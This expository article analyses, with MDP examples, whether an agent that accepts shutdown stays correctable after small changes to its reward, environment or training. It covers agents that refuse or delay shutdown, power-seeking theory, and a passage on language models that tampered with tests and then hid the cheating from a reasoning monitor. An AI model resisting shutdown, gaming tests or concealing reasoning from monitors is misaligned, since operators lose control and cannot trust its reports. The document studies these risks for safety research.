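# Whether an agent that accepts shutdown keeps doing so when its reward, environment or training changes slightly

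## Shutdown as a test of power-seeking, and what counts as a small change

In AI safety research, power-seeking means an agent's tendency to gain or keep the means of achieving many different goals, whatever its own goal is. Money, computing power and continued operation help with most goals, so an agent with almost any goal has some reason to hold on to them. The fear is that a very capable agent would do this at the expense of the people in charge of it. Much of the theoretical work is about how common this tendency is. Some researchers instead suppose that an agent does not seek power, at least in the sense that it lets people switch it off, and ask whether it would still let them after a slight change in its goal, surroundings or training. In practice there is always some such change, because nobody deploys exactly the agent they tested in exactly the same surroundings.

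### A robot and its off switch

The formal work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. Each action in each state earns a reward and leads to each possible next state with some probability. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

A small example is a parcel-sorting robot with two states, Asked and Off. In Asked, the robot is running and its operator has asked it to shut down. In Off, it earns nothing and stays off. While in Asked, the robot can press its own off switch, which earns a reward of 12 and leads to Off, or keep sorting, which earns 1 and leaves it in Asked. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so the probability p that the robot keeps sorting at each step in Asked fully describes its policy.

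The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces future rewards by multiplying them once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The value of a policy in a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards, and the optimal value is the highest value that any policy can reach. Pressing the switch at once is worth 12, sorting once and then pressing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, and sorting forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best policy is therefore to press at once.

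That verdict depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, normally sets γ close to 1, as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) notes. At γ = 0.95, sorting forever is worth 20, and the best policy for the same robot with the same rewards is never to press the switch. The examples below keep γ at 0.9.

### Why shutdown

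Shutdown is the plainest case of losing power, because an agent that is off can do nothing further towards any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It measures an agent's power in a given state by averaging, over many possible reward functions, how well the agent could do from there. The measure excludes the reward for the current state and is rescaled so that it does not grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, which no action leaves, the agent collects the same draw for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can settle in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. No state can score below 1/2, so an agent in a terminal state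 has the least possible power.

The argument that most agents avoid shutdown rests on counting reward functions. Every reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for some situation in which the agent could remain. After the swap, the parcel robot earns 1, once, for pressing the switch and 12 at every step for sorting, which is worth 120 in all. But the same swap doesn't always turn a reward function that favours staying on into one that favours shutdown. If sorting earned 5 and pressing earned 12, staying on would be best both before and after the swap. When there are many situations in which the agent could remain, there are many such swaps, so the reward functions that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average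 reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid terminal states. In their Pac-Man example, it is best not to run into a ghost under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's real score.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the counting argument to trained agents. They assume that training leaves the agent with a goal drawn at random from all the goals that fit its behaviour so far. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can reach none of the states it saw in training, and one action is certain to shut it down. Suppose it can reach n states that it can revisit often enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one. Then at least n out of every n + 1 goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least nine goals in ten, and the number of states that qualify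 grows as the discount factor γ approaches 1. These assumptions are strong, especially the random draw, since developers do not pick goals blindly.

How much follows from avoiding shutdown is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that, in these models, only a very particular reward function makes an agent shut down. But it objects that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that an agent that keeps itself running will also gather resources at other people's expense. This objection weakens forecasts of catastrophe much more than it weakens shutdown as a test, because an agent that shuts down when its operator asks cannot keep gathering resources, and the test needs no theory of what the agent would have done next.

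The counting results also don't exclude agents that pass. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) allows that artificial agents may have values that make them disinclined to seek power, and Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Such agents may be rare and still keep accepting shutdown after a small change to their rewards. If the parcel robot's two rewards were random draws between 0 and 1, pressing the switch would be best in only one case in twenty, since the reward for pressing must be more than ten times the reward for sorting. Yet a robot with rewards of 12 for pressing and 1 for sorting still presses when the 12 becomes 11.9. Swapping the two rewards would turn it against shutdown, but that would mean changing each by 11. Counting gives the share of goals that favour shutdown, but the effect of a small mistake depends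 on how far a given goal lies from the nearest one that doesn't.

### The safe set, and why near-optimal policies count

To state the test exactly, theorists define a safe set of states that count as shut down, in which people fully control the agent. The only formal requirement is that the agent never leaves the set once it has entered. For the robot, the safe set contains only Off. In a larger model, it might contain several states, such as powered down in the charging dock and powered down in the repair shop. Testing whether the agent accepts shutdown then means checking whether it reaches the safe set and how many steps it takes.

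The answer depends on the policy, and training seldom finds the best one. A policy is ε-optimal (near-optimal) if its value is less than ε below the optimal value in every state. If the robot keeps sorting with probability p at each step, its policy's value is 0.2p / (1 − 0.9p) lower than that of pressing at once, and it takes 1 / (1 − p) steps on average to switch off, counting the step on which it presses. If ε is 1, every such policy with p below 10/11 is ε-optimal, and the slowest of these take just under 11 steps on average.

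An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe set within N expected steps from any starting state. The robot's MDP is (11, 1)-safe. It is also (5, 0.5)-safe, because under every policy that loses less than 0.5, the robot switches off within about 4.3 steps on average. No N works at ε = 2, because a robot that sorts with probability 0.999 loses slightly less than 2 and takes a thousand steps on average to switch off, and this time grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

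The word "every" matters most in this definition, because it includes policies slightly worse than the best one. If the reward for pressing drops from 12 to 10.01, the best policy still presses at once, and a developer who checked only that policy would find nothing wrong. But sorting forever is worth 10, only 0.01 less, so a robot that misses the optimum by one part in a thousand may never switch off, and the MDP is no longer (N, 1)-safe for any N. Safety in this sense is a property of the goal and the environment together, and it covers any agent that pursues the goal well enough, including agents that training did not produce. It is still a modest kind of safety, since an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still meet the definition.

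### Reward, environment and policy

A change in the reward represents a mistake in specifying the goal. The robot's developers may have meant pressing the switch to be worth 12 but entered 9.5 because they misjudged how long the robot would be in service. The best policy is then to keep sorting forever. Such errors may not show up in training. Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a video game in which developers train an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn identical rewards in every training level, but if the coin is moved elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the end. The difference between the two goals is zero over the training levels but large over all possible levels, so calling a change "small" is meaningless without specifying the distance used to measure it.

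A change in the environment, meaning the states and transition probabilities, represents deployment in a new setting. For example, the robot might move to a second warehouse where the off switch fails one time in twenty. Pressing the switch is still the best action at every step, and a robot that keeps pressing shuts down after 1.05 steps on average instead of 1. The new warehouse might also contain rooms that the first one lacked, in which case comparing the two requires some way to match their states. Since the reward is part of the MDP, a theorem about similar MDPs can cover a wrong reward as well as a new setting, provided that its measure of distance between MDPs accounts for both.

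Further training changes the policy itself, and how much the policy can safely change depends on where it starts. When a company fine-tunes a finished model for a new customer, for example, the probabilities of the model's actions shift. If the robot's p rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the average time to shutdown barely changes, from about 1.01 steps to 1.02. If p starts at 0.98, the same increase doubles the average time from 50 steps to 100, and if p starts at 0.99, the robot never shuts down.

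The effect of a change in reward or environment also depends on whether the agent chooses a new policy in response. If the developers retrain the robot on the mistaken reward of 9.5, or if the robot plans using that reward, the near-optimal policies of the altered MDP describe what it will do, and those policies avoid the switch if the robot comes close enough to the optimum. If the robot runs on a frozen policy, the changed reward has no effect and the robot presses the switch as before. A new warehouse still affects a robot with a frozen policy, because it meets different situations there, but its rule for responding to them stays the same. A language model that has finished training is closer to the frozen robot than to the planning one.

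### Continuity and sudden jumps

A quantity is continuous if its change can be kept below any given size by making the change in conditions small enough. The robot's optimal value is continuous. It equals the larger of the reward for pressing and 10, so when the reward for pressing falls from 12 to 11.9, the optimal value also falls by 0.1.

A small change in reward can change an agent's behaviour completely while barely changing the optimal value. When the reward for pressing is 10.001, the best policy shuts down with probability 1. When the reward is 9.999, the best policy sorts for ever and the probability of shutdown is 0, but the optimal value has fallen only from 10.001 to 10. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from this gap between value and behaviour. It is often easy to prove that an agent will lose little reward after a small change, but that does not by itself establish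 that the agent will still shut down.

Some quantities can jump in only one direction after a small change. Suppose the reward for pressing is exactly 10, so that pressing and sorting tie, and the robot settles ties by pressing. It then switches off with probability 1. If the reward is lowered by any amount, the probability drops to 0, but if the reward is raised, the probability stays at 1. A quantity that can drop suddenly after a small change but cannot jump up is called upper semicontinuous. This is dangerous in a measure of safety because a tiny change can make a safe agent unsafe.

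A lower semicontinuous quantity may jump up under a small change but cannot drop suddenly. For example, a robot with a frozen policy that never presses the switch, in a building that never loses power, has probability 0 of ending up off. If we add a one-in-a-million chance at each step of a power cut that shuts the robot down for good, the probability that it eventually ends up off jumps to 1, though the average wait is a million steps. Changing the chance of a power cut by less than one in a million then leaves it above zero, so the probability of ending up off stays at 1. A small enough change therefore never makes things suddenly worse, which is what a safety guarantee needs. But lowering the chance of a power cut by one in a million removes the guarantee altogether, and no engineer could promise to keep changes smaller than that.

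In a January 2024 preprint, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna ask whether an agent known to be safe in one setting, meaning that it does not resist shutdown, is also safe in a similar setting. They have in mind the common practice of testing a model in one environment and deploying it in another. They assume a safe agent and do not say how to build one, so their results can only extend an existing safety guarantee. They consider two kinds of agent: one that follows some near-optimal policy for a known reward, and one that follows a fixed policy, such as a language model. The near-optimal agent is not guaranteed to stay safe in general, but it does stay safe if the new setting has no state outside the safe set that closely resembles shutdown.

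## Small changes to the reward: margins and ties

Suppose only the rewards change. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same, and the agent either retrains on the new rewards or plans with them. Whether it still accepts shutdown depends on how much more shutting down is worth to it than the best alternative, and on how heavily it weights future rewards.

### How far values can move

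Let x be the largest change in any reward, over all states and actions. An agent with a fixed policy then earns at most x more or less at each step, so the value of its policy changes by at most x + γx + γ²x + … = x/(1 − γ). The optimal value also changes by at most x/(1 − γ). The old optimal policy loses at most this much under the new reward, so the new optimal value is at most this much lower than the old one. Swapping the old and new rewards in the argument shows that it is also at most this much higher.

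The same bound holds for the optimal value of an action, meaning what the agent gets if it takes that action now and behaves optimally afterwards. Xu (2025) proves this in *The Policy Cliff*, a mathematical study of how the behaviour of language models depends on their rewards. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state. The immediate reward changes by at most x. If d is the largest change in any action's value, the second term changes by at most γd. So d ≤ x + γd, which rearranges to d ≤ x/(1 − γ).

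With γ = 0.9, no value moves by more than 10x. The limit rises to 100x with γ = 0.99 and to 1,000x with γ = 0.999, because an error that recurs at every step adds up over a longer future.

### From a margin to a tolerance

An operator asks a robot with discount factor γ = 0.99 to shut down, and asks only once. If the robot accepts, it earns 1 and nothing afterwards. If it refuses, it can't reverse that choice. It then works forever and earns 0.008 at every step, which has a discounted value of 0.008/(1 − 0.99) = 0.8. The margin is the value of accepting minus the value of the best alternative, so in this example it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

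A change in reward can lower the value of accepting by at most x/(1 − γ) and raise the value of refusing by at most the same amount, so it can shrink the margin by at most 2x/(1 − γ). Accepting therefore stays the better choice as long as x is below margin × (1 − γ)/2. For this robot the tolerance is 0.2 × 0.01/2 = 0.001. The same factor of two applies whenever an agent picks the highest-scoring action. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives the result for errors in the scores themselves: an error of a given size can change the chosen action only in states where the best action leads by at most twice that error.

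No general formula can guarantee a larger tolerance than this, because the robot's tolerance is exactly 0.001 if the rewards after shutdown may change too. If every reward on the accepting side falls by 0.001, the robot earns 0.999 for accepting and −0.001 at every step while it is off, so accepting is worth 0.9. If the reward for working also rises by 0.001, to 0.009 a step, refusing is worth 0.9 as well. Any larger change of the same kind makes the robot refuse. A reward function that a developer has fitted to examples of a working robot could easily give an odd reward, such as a negative one, to a robot that is off. If the developer can fix that reward at zero, the robot keeps accepting shutdown until the change x satisfies 1 − x = 0.8 + 100x, so the tolerance nearly doubles, to about 0.00198.

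The effect of an error depends on which reward is wrong as well as on the error's size. The robot still shuts down if the developer enters 0.9 instead of 1 as the reward for accepting, an error of 0.1. But if the developer enters 0.0101 instead of 0.008 as the reward for a step of work, an error of only 0.0021, refusing is worth 1.01 and the robot never shuts down. The tolerance of 0.001 protects against both kinds of error only if it holds for every action in every state. A reward function that is accurate on average may not meet that condition.

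The tolerance also shrinks as the robot discounts future rewards less. If γ is raised to 0.999 and the reward for work is cut to 0.0008 a step, refusing is still worth 0.8 and the margin is still 0.2, but the tolerance falls to 0.0001. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would bring it back to 0.001, but this wouldn't make the robot safer, since the developer's errors would presumably grow with the rewards.

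### When refusing only postpones the choice

Most shutdown requests can be repeated. Suppose the same robot faces the request again at every step until it accepts, and each refusal earns 0.008. Refusing once and then accepting is worth 0.008 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.998, so the margin for a single decision falls from 0.2 to 0.002. Refusing every time is still worth only 0.8.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) describes the same pattern with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. The standard value of eating cake is calculated as if the agent will eat it once and then always abstain, but an agent that prefers cake today will eat it again tomorrow. A small error in the agent's estimates can therefore lead it to the worst policy available. For the robot, an error slightly above 0.001 in each of its two value estimates is enough to make it judge, at every step, that refusing once more is the better choice.

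An error in the reward itself does much less damage. For the one-step margin of 0.002, the formula gives a tolerance of only 0.00001, but the true tolerance is still 0.001, a hundred times larger. If accepting is worth A and a step of work earns r, accepting now is better than refusing for one step and then accepting when A > r + γA. This is equivalent to A > r/(1 − γ), the condition for accepting to be better than refusing forever. A mistake in the reward for accepting lowers the value of accepting now and of accepting a step later by nearly the same amount, so most of it cancels.

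The small one-step margin does its harm when the robot is merely near-optimal. If it accepts with probability a at each step, its policy loses 0.002(1 − a)/(0.01 + 0.99a) compared with accepting at once. At a = 1/101, or about 0.0099, the loss is 0.1, and the robot takes 101 steps on average to shut down. Every policy that accepts slightly more often than this is 0.1-optimal, so the MDP is (101, 0.1)-safe and no better. The waiting time grows steeply with the loss that one is prepared to allow:

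| Allowed loss ε | Longest average time to shutdown, in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 34 |
| 0.10 | 101 |
| 0.15 | 301 |
| 0.19 | 1,901 |
| 0.20 | no limit |

A policy that never accepts shutdown scores exactly 0.2 below the optimum. At ε = 0.2, a near-optimal policy can therefore accept shutdown arbitrarily rarely, and for any larger ε, a policy that never accepts is also near-optimal.

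For ordinary tasks, a small margin is reassuring. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that an agent is more likely to confuse two actions when their values are close, but that it then loses little by choosing the wrong one. With shutdown, a mistake that loses the agent little can still matter a great deal to other people. The robot that takes 101 steps gives up a tenth of the reward it could have had, but its operator may have needed it to stop at the first request.

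In the irreversible version, a robot that refuses with probability 0.01 loses only 0.002, but one time in a hundred it never shuts down, so its average time to shutdown is infinite. That MDP is not (N, ε)-safe for any N, however small ε is. The definition of safety therefore suits only situations in which the agent can still be made to shut down after a refusal.

### A guarantee for all near-optimal policies

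The bound on values gives a guarantee for every near-optimal policy. If an MDP is (N, ε)-safe and no reward changes by more than x, the altered MDP is (N, ε − 2x/(1 − γ))-safe, provided that ε > 2x/(1 − γ).

This holds because changing the rewards shifts any policy's value and the optimal value by at most x/(1 − γ) each. A policy that loses less than ε − 2x/(1 − γ) under the new rewards therefore loses less than ε under the old ones, and by assumption it reaches the safe set within N expected steps. The expected number of steps depends only on the policy and the transition probabilities, which have not changed, so the same N holds under the new rewards.

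This derivation is elementary and uses familiar ingredients, but it is not a theorem taken from the literature. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses a similar lemma, which shows that the best policy for one set of rewards remains near-optimal for a slightly different set. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, also convert a near-optimal policy for the altered MDP into one for the original. Their theorem allows the states and transitions to change as well, so it requires the safe set to be isolated and gives a slightly longer time to shutdown. Changing only the rewards cannot add a state that resembles shutdown or redirect the agent to one, so the derivation above does not require the safe set to be isolated.

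With the repeated request, the robot's MDP is (101, 0.1)-safe, and it is still (101, 0.06)-safe after a change of 0.0002 in the rewards. The bound of 101 steps is cautious, since even after the worst such change every 0.06-optimal policy shuts down within 61 steps on average. A change of 0.0005 reduces the 0.1 to zero, but other rows of the table still give a guarantee. The MDP is also (301, 0.15)-safe, so after a change of 0.0005 it is (301, 0.05)-safe. The row for 0.19 gives (1,901, 0.01)-safety after a change of 0.0009, so the guarantee covers changes almost as large as the robot's full tolerance of 0.001.

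Each 0.0001 of possible error in the reward reduces by 0.02 the value that the agent can lose while still counting as safe. A team that is unsure of its reward function must therefore train an agent that comes closer to the optimum for that same function, or accept a longer wait.

### Ties

When two or more actions are exactly tied for best, the margin is zero, and so is the tolerance. Xu mainly studies this case.

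Xu shows that the set of optimal actions is upper hemicontinuous. For a finite number of actions, this means that a small enough change in reward can remove actions from the set but cannot add any. A suboptimal action is worse than the best one by some positive amount, and a small enough change cannot close that gap. But even the slightest change can remove an action that was tied for best. If each state has only one optimal action, the policy stays the same under small enough changes. If there are ties, the agent has to choose among the tied actions by some rule, and its choice can change abruptly, as the parcel robot's did when pressing and sorting were both worth 10.

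Xu proves this by working backwards from values to rewards. Suppose that actions a₁ and a₂ are tied in some state and that the agent's rule picks a₁. Xu raises the value of a₂ by a small amount h and leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged. Exactly one set of rewards produces these new values, because the reward for each action must equal its value minus γ times the expected best value in the next state. The best value in the tied state has risen by h, so actions that lead there need slightly lower rewards to keep their own values unchanged. Xu shows that no reward changes by more than (1 + γ)h. Under the new rewards a₂ is strictly best, so the agent must switch to it, however small h is.

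Choosing at random among the tied actions does not remove the jump. If m actions are tied and the agent chooses each with probability 1/m, a tiny change can shift all the probability onto one of them. Xu measures the jump by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The jump here is (m − 1)/m, which is 1/2 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

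How much this matters for shutdown depends on which actions are tied. If nine of the tied actions lead to shutdown and one refuses it, the probability of refusing can jump from 0.1 to 1. If all ten lead to shutdown on the next step, the policy can change just as much without delaying shutdown.

These jumps don't conflict with the guarantee for near-optimal policies. When accepting shutdown is tied with refusing it for ever, some optimal policy never shuts down, so the MDP was not (N, ε)-safe before the reward changed.

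Developers often choose rewards that create exact ties, which would almost never occur if rewards were arbitrary numbers. Some proposals for safe shutdown deliberately create a tie by making the agent indifferent between stopping and carrying on. Xu argues that ties are also common in language models, because many wordings are equally good and because developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whatever reasoning led to it. But Xu's theorems assume a discounted model, in which a correct answer is worth less if it arrives later, so these ties are exact only between answers of the same length.

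*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers, are highly oversensitive. They give different scores to equally good answers, so small, meaningless differences decide between answers that should tie. In the paper's experiments, which all used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, grouping similar scores together led to better policies. Grouping restores exact ties, which removes one source of arbitrary preference, but something other than the reward then has to decide between the tied answers.

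### Smoothing the jump with entropy

Xu's remedy is entropy regularization, which adds a bonus to the reward when the agent spreads its probability over several actions. Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and about 0.69 when it chooses between two actions with equal probability. The temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(action value/α), where the value includes future bonuses. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than x, this policy changes by at most x/(2α(1 − γ)) in total variation at any state, so it varies continuously with the reward instead of jumping.

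With the entropy bonus, the agent sometimes takes the worse action. In the irreversible example, where accepting is worth 1 and refusing 0.8, a robot with temperature 0.05 refuses with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.2/0.05)), or about 1.8% of the time. A worst-case reward change of 0.0002 cuts the margin to 0.16 and raises refusals to about 3.9%. This shift of about two percentage points is far smaller than the 20 that Xu's bound allows. But a robot without the bonus would accept every time, before and after the change, because 0.0002 is well within the tolerance of 0.001. Lowering the temperature to 0.02 reduces refusals to about 0.005%, or 0.03% after the change, but it also makes the refusal probability change two and a half times as steeply with the margin near a tie. Entropy only adds refusals when the margin is large, but it helps near a tie, where the robot refuses about half the time whichever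 action a small error favors.

These figures assume that the robot receives the bonus only when it decides whether to accept. If the robot also has two equally good ways of working at each step after refusing, and the bonus stops at shutdown, the bonus for choosing between them is about 0.035 a step, four times the reward for the work. Refusing is then worth about 4.2 against 1 for accepting, and the robot practically never shuts down. When the operator repeats the request, the bonus for hesitating has a similar effect even without a choice of work. At temperature 0.05, the robot accepts only about 6.5% of the time at each step and takes about 15 steps on average to accept. A bonus for randomness rewards an agent for keeping its options open, which is close to rewarding it for having power. The effect cancels if every state, including being off, offers the same number of actions, as in Xu's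 model, but not if training ends the episode at shutdown.

Developers of language models more often penalise the agent for departing from the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. They measure the departure by KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every action the same probability. An agent can avoid this penalty entirely by copying the base model, so it gains nothing from having more options. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker in favour of what the base model would have done, which favours accepting shutdown only if the base model accepts it.

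More general research also supports both methods. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that an agent with a regularized policy behaves as if an adversary were about to alter its rewards within certain limits, and that its performance carries over to changes within those limits. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), agents trained on altered rewards in two control simulations did better with some entropy regularization than with none, but too much made them do worse. These results concern the reward an agent earns after a change, not whether it still accepts shutdown.

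### How much of this applies to language models

Xu's theorems cover text generation if one treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. The claim that they explain the failures of actual language models has much weaker support, because most of the evidence is Xu's reinterpretation of other people's experiments.

The most striking case comes from experiments with OpenAI's o3-mini models on programming tasks. When the reward depended only on whether the code passed its tests, the models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating came close to 80%. In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI's researchers also penalised an agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent cheated less, but when it did cheat, its reasoning looked innocent. Xu interprets this as a policy jump, but admits that the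 size of the change in reward is unknown and may have been significant. The case therefore gives little support to the theorem, which concerns arbitrarily small changes, because a large change in reward can produce new behaviour even where no actions were tied.

Other cases have the same weakness. One group of researchers controlled the length of a model's reasoning by deducting 0.0003 for each token above or below a target. Xu presents this deduction as a tie-breaker, but an answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, and a correct answer earns only 1. In another study, training on human feedback raised human evaluators' scores for a model by 9.4 points while its true performance fell by 1.8. This study shows what happens when a reward leaves out something important, not that a small change in reward can have a large effect.

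Xu also ran an experiment to test the theory. Xu trained two versions of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data with three reward models, one each for safety, human values and general quality. The only difference in training was a "slight modification" to the safety reward model, but the two versions scored quite differently on several safety and values benchmarks. A third version, trained with the original reward models but without about 200 ambiguous prompts, was also quite different from the first.

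Xu calls the comparison of the first two versions strong evidence, but the description does not give the size of the modification or mention repeated runs. Repeats matter because, as Xu notes elsewhere, random variation in training can make one run differ from the next. The training also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, so the theorem about jumps does not strictly apply. For a reward change of size x, Xu's argument for entropy also limits the change in policy here to x/(2 × 0.001 × (1 − γ)), which is 50,000x at γ = 0.99. This limit would allow a complete change of behaviour after a reward change of only 0.00002, so a steep slope and a true jump would look alike in the results.

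Xu lists the lack of systematic empirical tests of the theory's quantitative predictions as a limitation. A fair test would measure the largest difference between two reward models, train several copies of the language model on each, and check whether copies trained on different reward models differ more than copies trained on the same one.

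## Learned rewards: which measure of error protects shutdown

A worst-case bound on the error in a reward is easy to use but hard to obtain. Developers often learn the reward by asking people which of two outputs is better and fitting a reward model whose scores agree with the answers. They then measure the model's average error on examples they held back, but this average can hide a large error in a rare situation.

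Shutdown requests are rare. Suppose they make up 1 in 10,000 training states and the average error in the reward is e. If all of the error falls on the requests, it averages 10,000e there. The robot with discount factor 0.99 is certain to keep accepting shutdown only if no reward is wrong by more than 0.001, so e can be at most 0.0000001. The root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight, so its limit is looser, at 0.00001. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines a family of measures that runs from the mean squared error to the largest squared error, but no measure includes errors in situations that are missing from the data.

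Developers of language models usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. If 1 pair in 10,000 compares accepting shutdown with refusing it, a reward model that gets every such pair wrong can still be 99.99% accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that accuracy on a standard benchmark can also mislead when the benchmark's outputs differ from those of the model being trained. In the experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), accuracy correlated with how well the resulting policies performed, but reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

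Even a reward model that ranks outputs correctly may not train an agent to accept shutdown. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad output if the reward model scores that output above the policy's current average, even when the best output scores higher. So if a reward model gives partial credit for politely refusing shutdown, the agent could keep refusing for a long time, although accepting would earn it more reward.

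### From average error to regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when a low average error in the learned reward is enough to guarantee low regret. Training error is the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the data, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret is how far a policy's value falls short of the best possible value under the true reward, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible values, so it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

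They show that a low enough training error guarantees low regret if the data include every action in every state. This holds because no single error can exceed the average error divided by the rarest case's share of the data. For shutdown, the rarest case is probably what happens after a refusal, since robots that accept shutdown generate hardly any data on it. If that case makes up one in a million examples, the average error must be below one billionth to guarantee that every error is below 0.001.

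Their negative result is that for any fixed training error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. Suppose a bad policy's states and actions make up a tiny share of the data. If the reward model gives all of them the highest possible reward and is correct everywhere else, its average error is at most that share, but the bad policy becomes optimal. In the robot's case, suppose that refusing shutdown and working afterwards make up one in a million examples, and that the learned reward for each such step is 1 instead of 0.008. The average error is less than one in a million, but refusing is now worth 100 and accepting is worth 1.

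More data of the same kind reduces the average error, but shutdown requests remain just as rare in the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes reweighting the data to match what the current policy produces. This corrects for changes in the policy during training, but requests remain rare if the policy seldom receives them. Deliberately collecting examples of shutdown would help more. If requests made up a tenth of the data, an average error of 0.0001 would keep the error at requests within 0.001. The data would also have to cover what follows a refusal.

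Low regret does not guarantee shutdown either, because regret is an average over everything that might happen to the agent. Suppose the robot earns 0.008 a step for working and nothing for idling, and a request arrives with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step. At the start, the best policy is worth about 0.802, a policy that works but refuses every request is worth 0.8, and the worst policy is worth 0. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, the regret from working but refusing every request is only 0.24%, so a guarantee that regret stays below 1% would not rule it out. From the moment of a request, accepting is worth 1, refusing and working is worth 0.8, and refusing and idling is worth 0, so the same policy has a regret of 20%. A developer who wants a regret bound to protect shutdown should therefore calculate regret from the request onwards.

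### Staying close to a known policy

The damage from a reward error also depends on how hard the agent optimizes. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that, for a reward model with a given error, regret can grow in proportion to the square root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Choosing from 100 answers instead of one can therefore multiply the regret from the same error by about ten.

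One response is to keep the agent close to a base policy, as the KL penalty does for language models. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the learned reward correlates with the true one in the situations the base policy meets. In its traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but the correlation breaks down when an agent maximizes speed. The assumption is realistic because it allows arbitrarily large errors in situations the base policy rarely meets. For the same reason, it offers little protection at a shutdown request. If the learned reward is exact except at requests, which make up 1 in 10,000 states and have an average true reward, an error of ten standard deviations at every request still leaves a correlation of 0.995.

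Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing departures from the base policy gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. The penalty they recommend compares how often the new policy and the base policy visit each state and take each action there, with future visits discounted. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows very quickly when the new policy often visits states or takes actions that are rare under the base policy. The usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions.

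The penalties differ greatly in size for the robot. Suppose the base policy refuses one request in 10,000 and the new policy refuses every request, but the two otherwise behave alike. Averaged over discounted time, the KL penalty on actions is about 0.0009, because the policies differ only at the moment of the request. The KL penalty on visits is about 0.09, because the new policy spends about 1% of its discounted time working after a refusal. The chi-squared penalty on visits is nearly 100. In experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language-model training, penalties on visits led to better true performance than optimizing the flawed reward alone. Penalties on actions were hard to tune in some environments.

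Fluri and colleagues show that a low training error can still lead to high regret when training includes a penalty for departing from the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a policy can earn a very high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no gain in true reward. Moving a little probability onto an output adds KL divergence that grows only with the logarithm of how rare the output was, while the gain in learned reward grows with the size of the error. A KL penalty can work if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Neither condition clearly holds for shutdown, where a reward model that has seen few requests may make the same mistake on all of them.

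### Different numbers, same behavior

Two rewards can differ greatly and still lead to the same behavior, although so far a smaller difference has meant more safety. Multiplying every reward by a million, for example, doesn't change any of the agent's decisions. Potential shaping also leaves decisions unchanged. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for the starting state's term, which is the same whatever the agent does.

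For the robot, let Φ be −100 when it is off and 0 everywhere else. The reward for accepting shutdown falls from 1 to −98, and the robot now earns 1 at every step while it is off. The total value of accepting is still −98 + 0.99 × 100 = 1, and refusing is still worth 0.8, so the robot behaves identically under both reward functions. However, a developer who compared the two functions number by number would find an error of 99.

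Plain distance can also be misleadingly small. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward multiplied by a tiny positive number is very close to the same reward multiplied by the corresponding negative number, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. If the robot's rewards are divided by 10,000, reversing their signs then changes each one by at most 0.0002, but the robot switches from accepting shutdown to refusing it.

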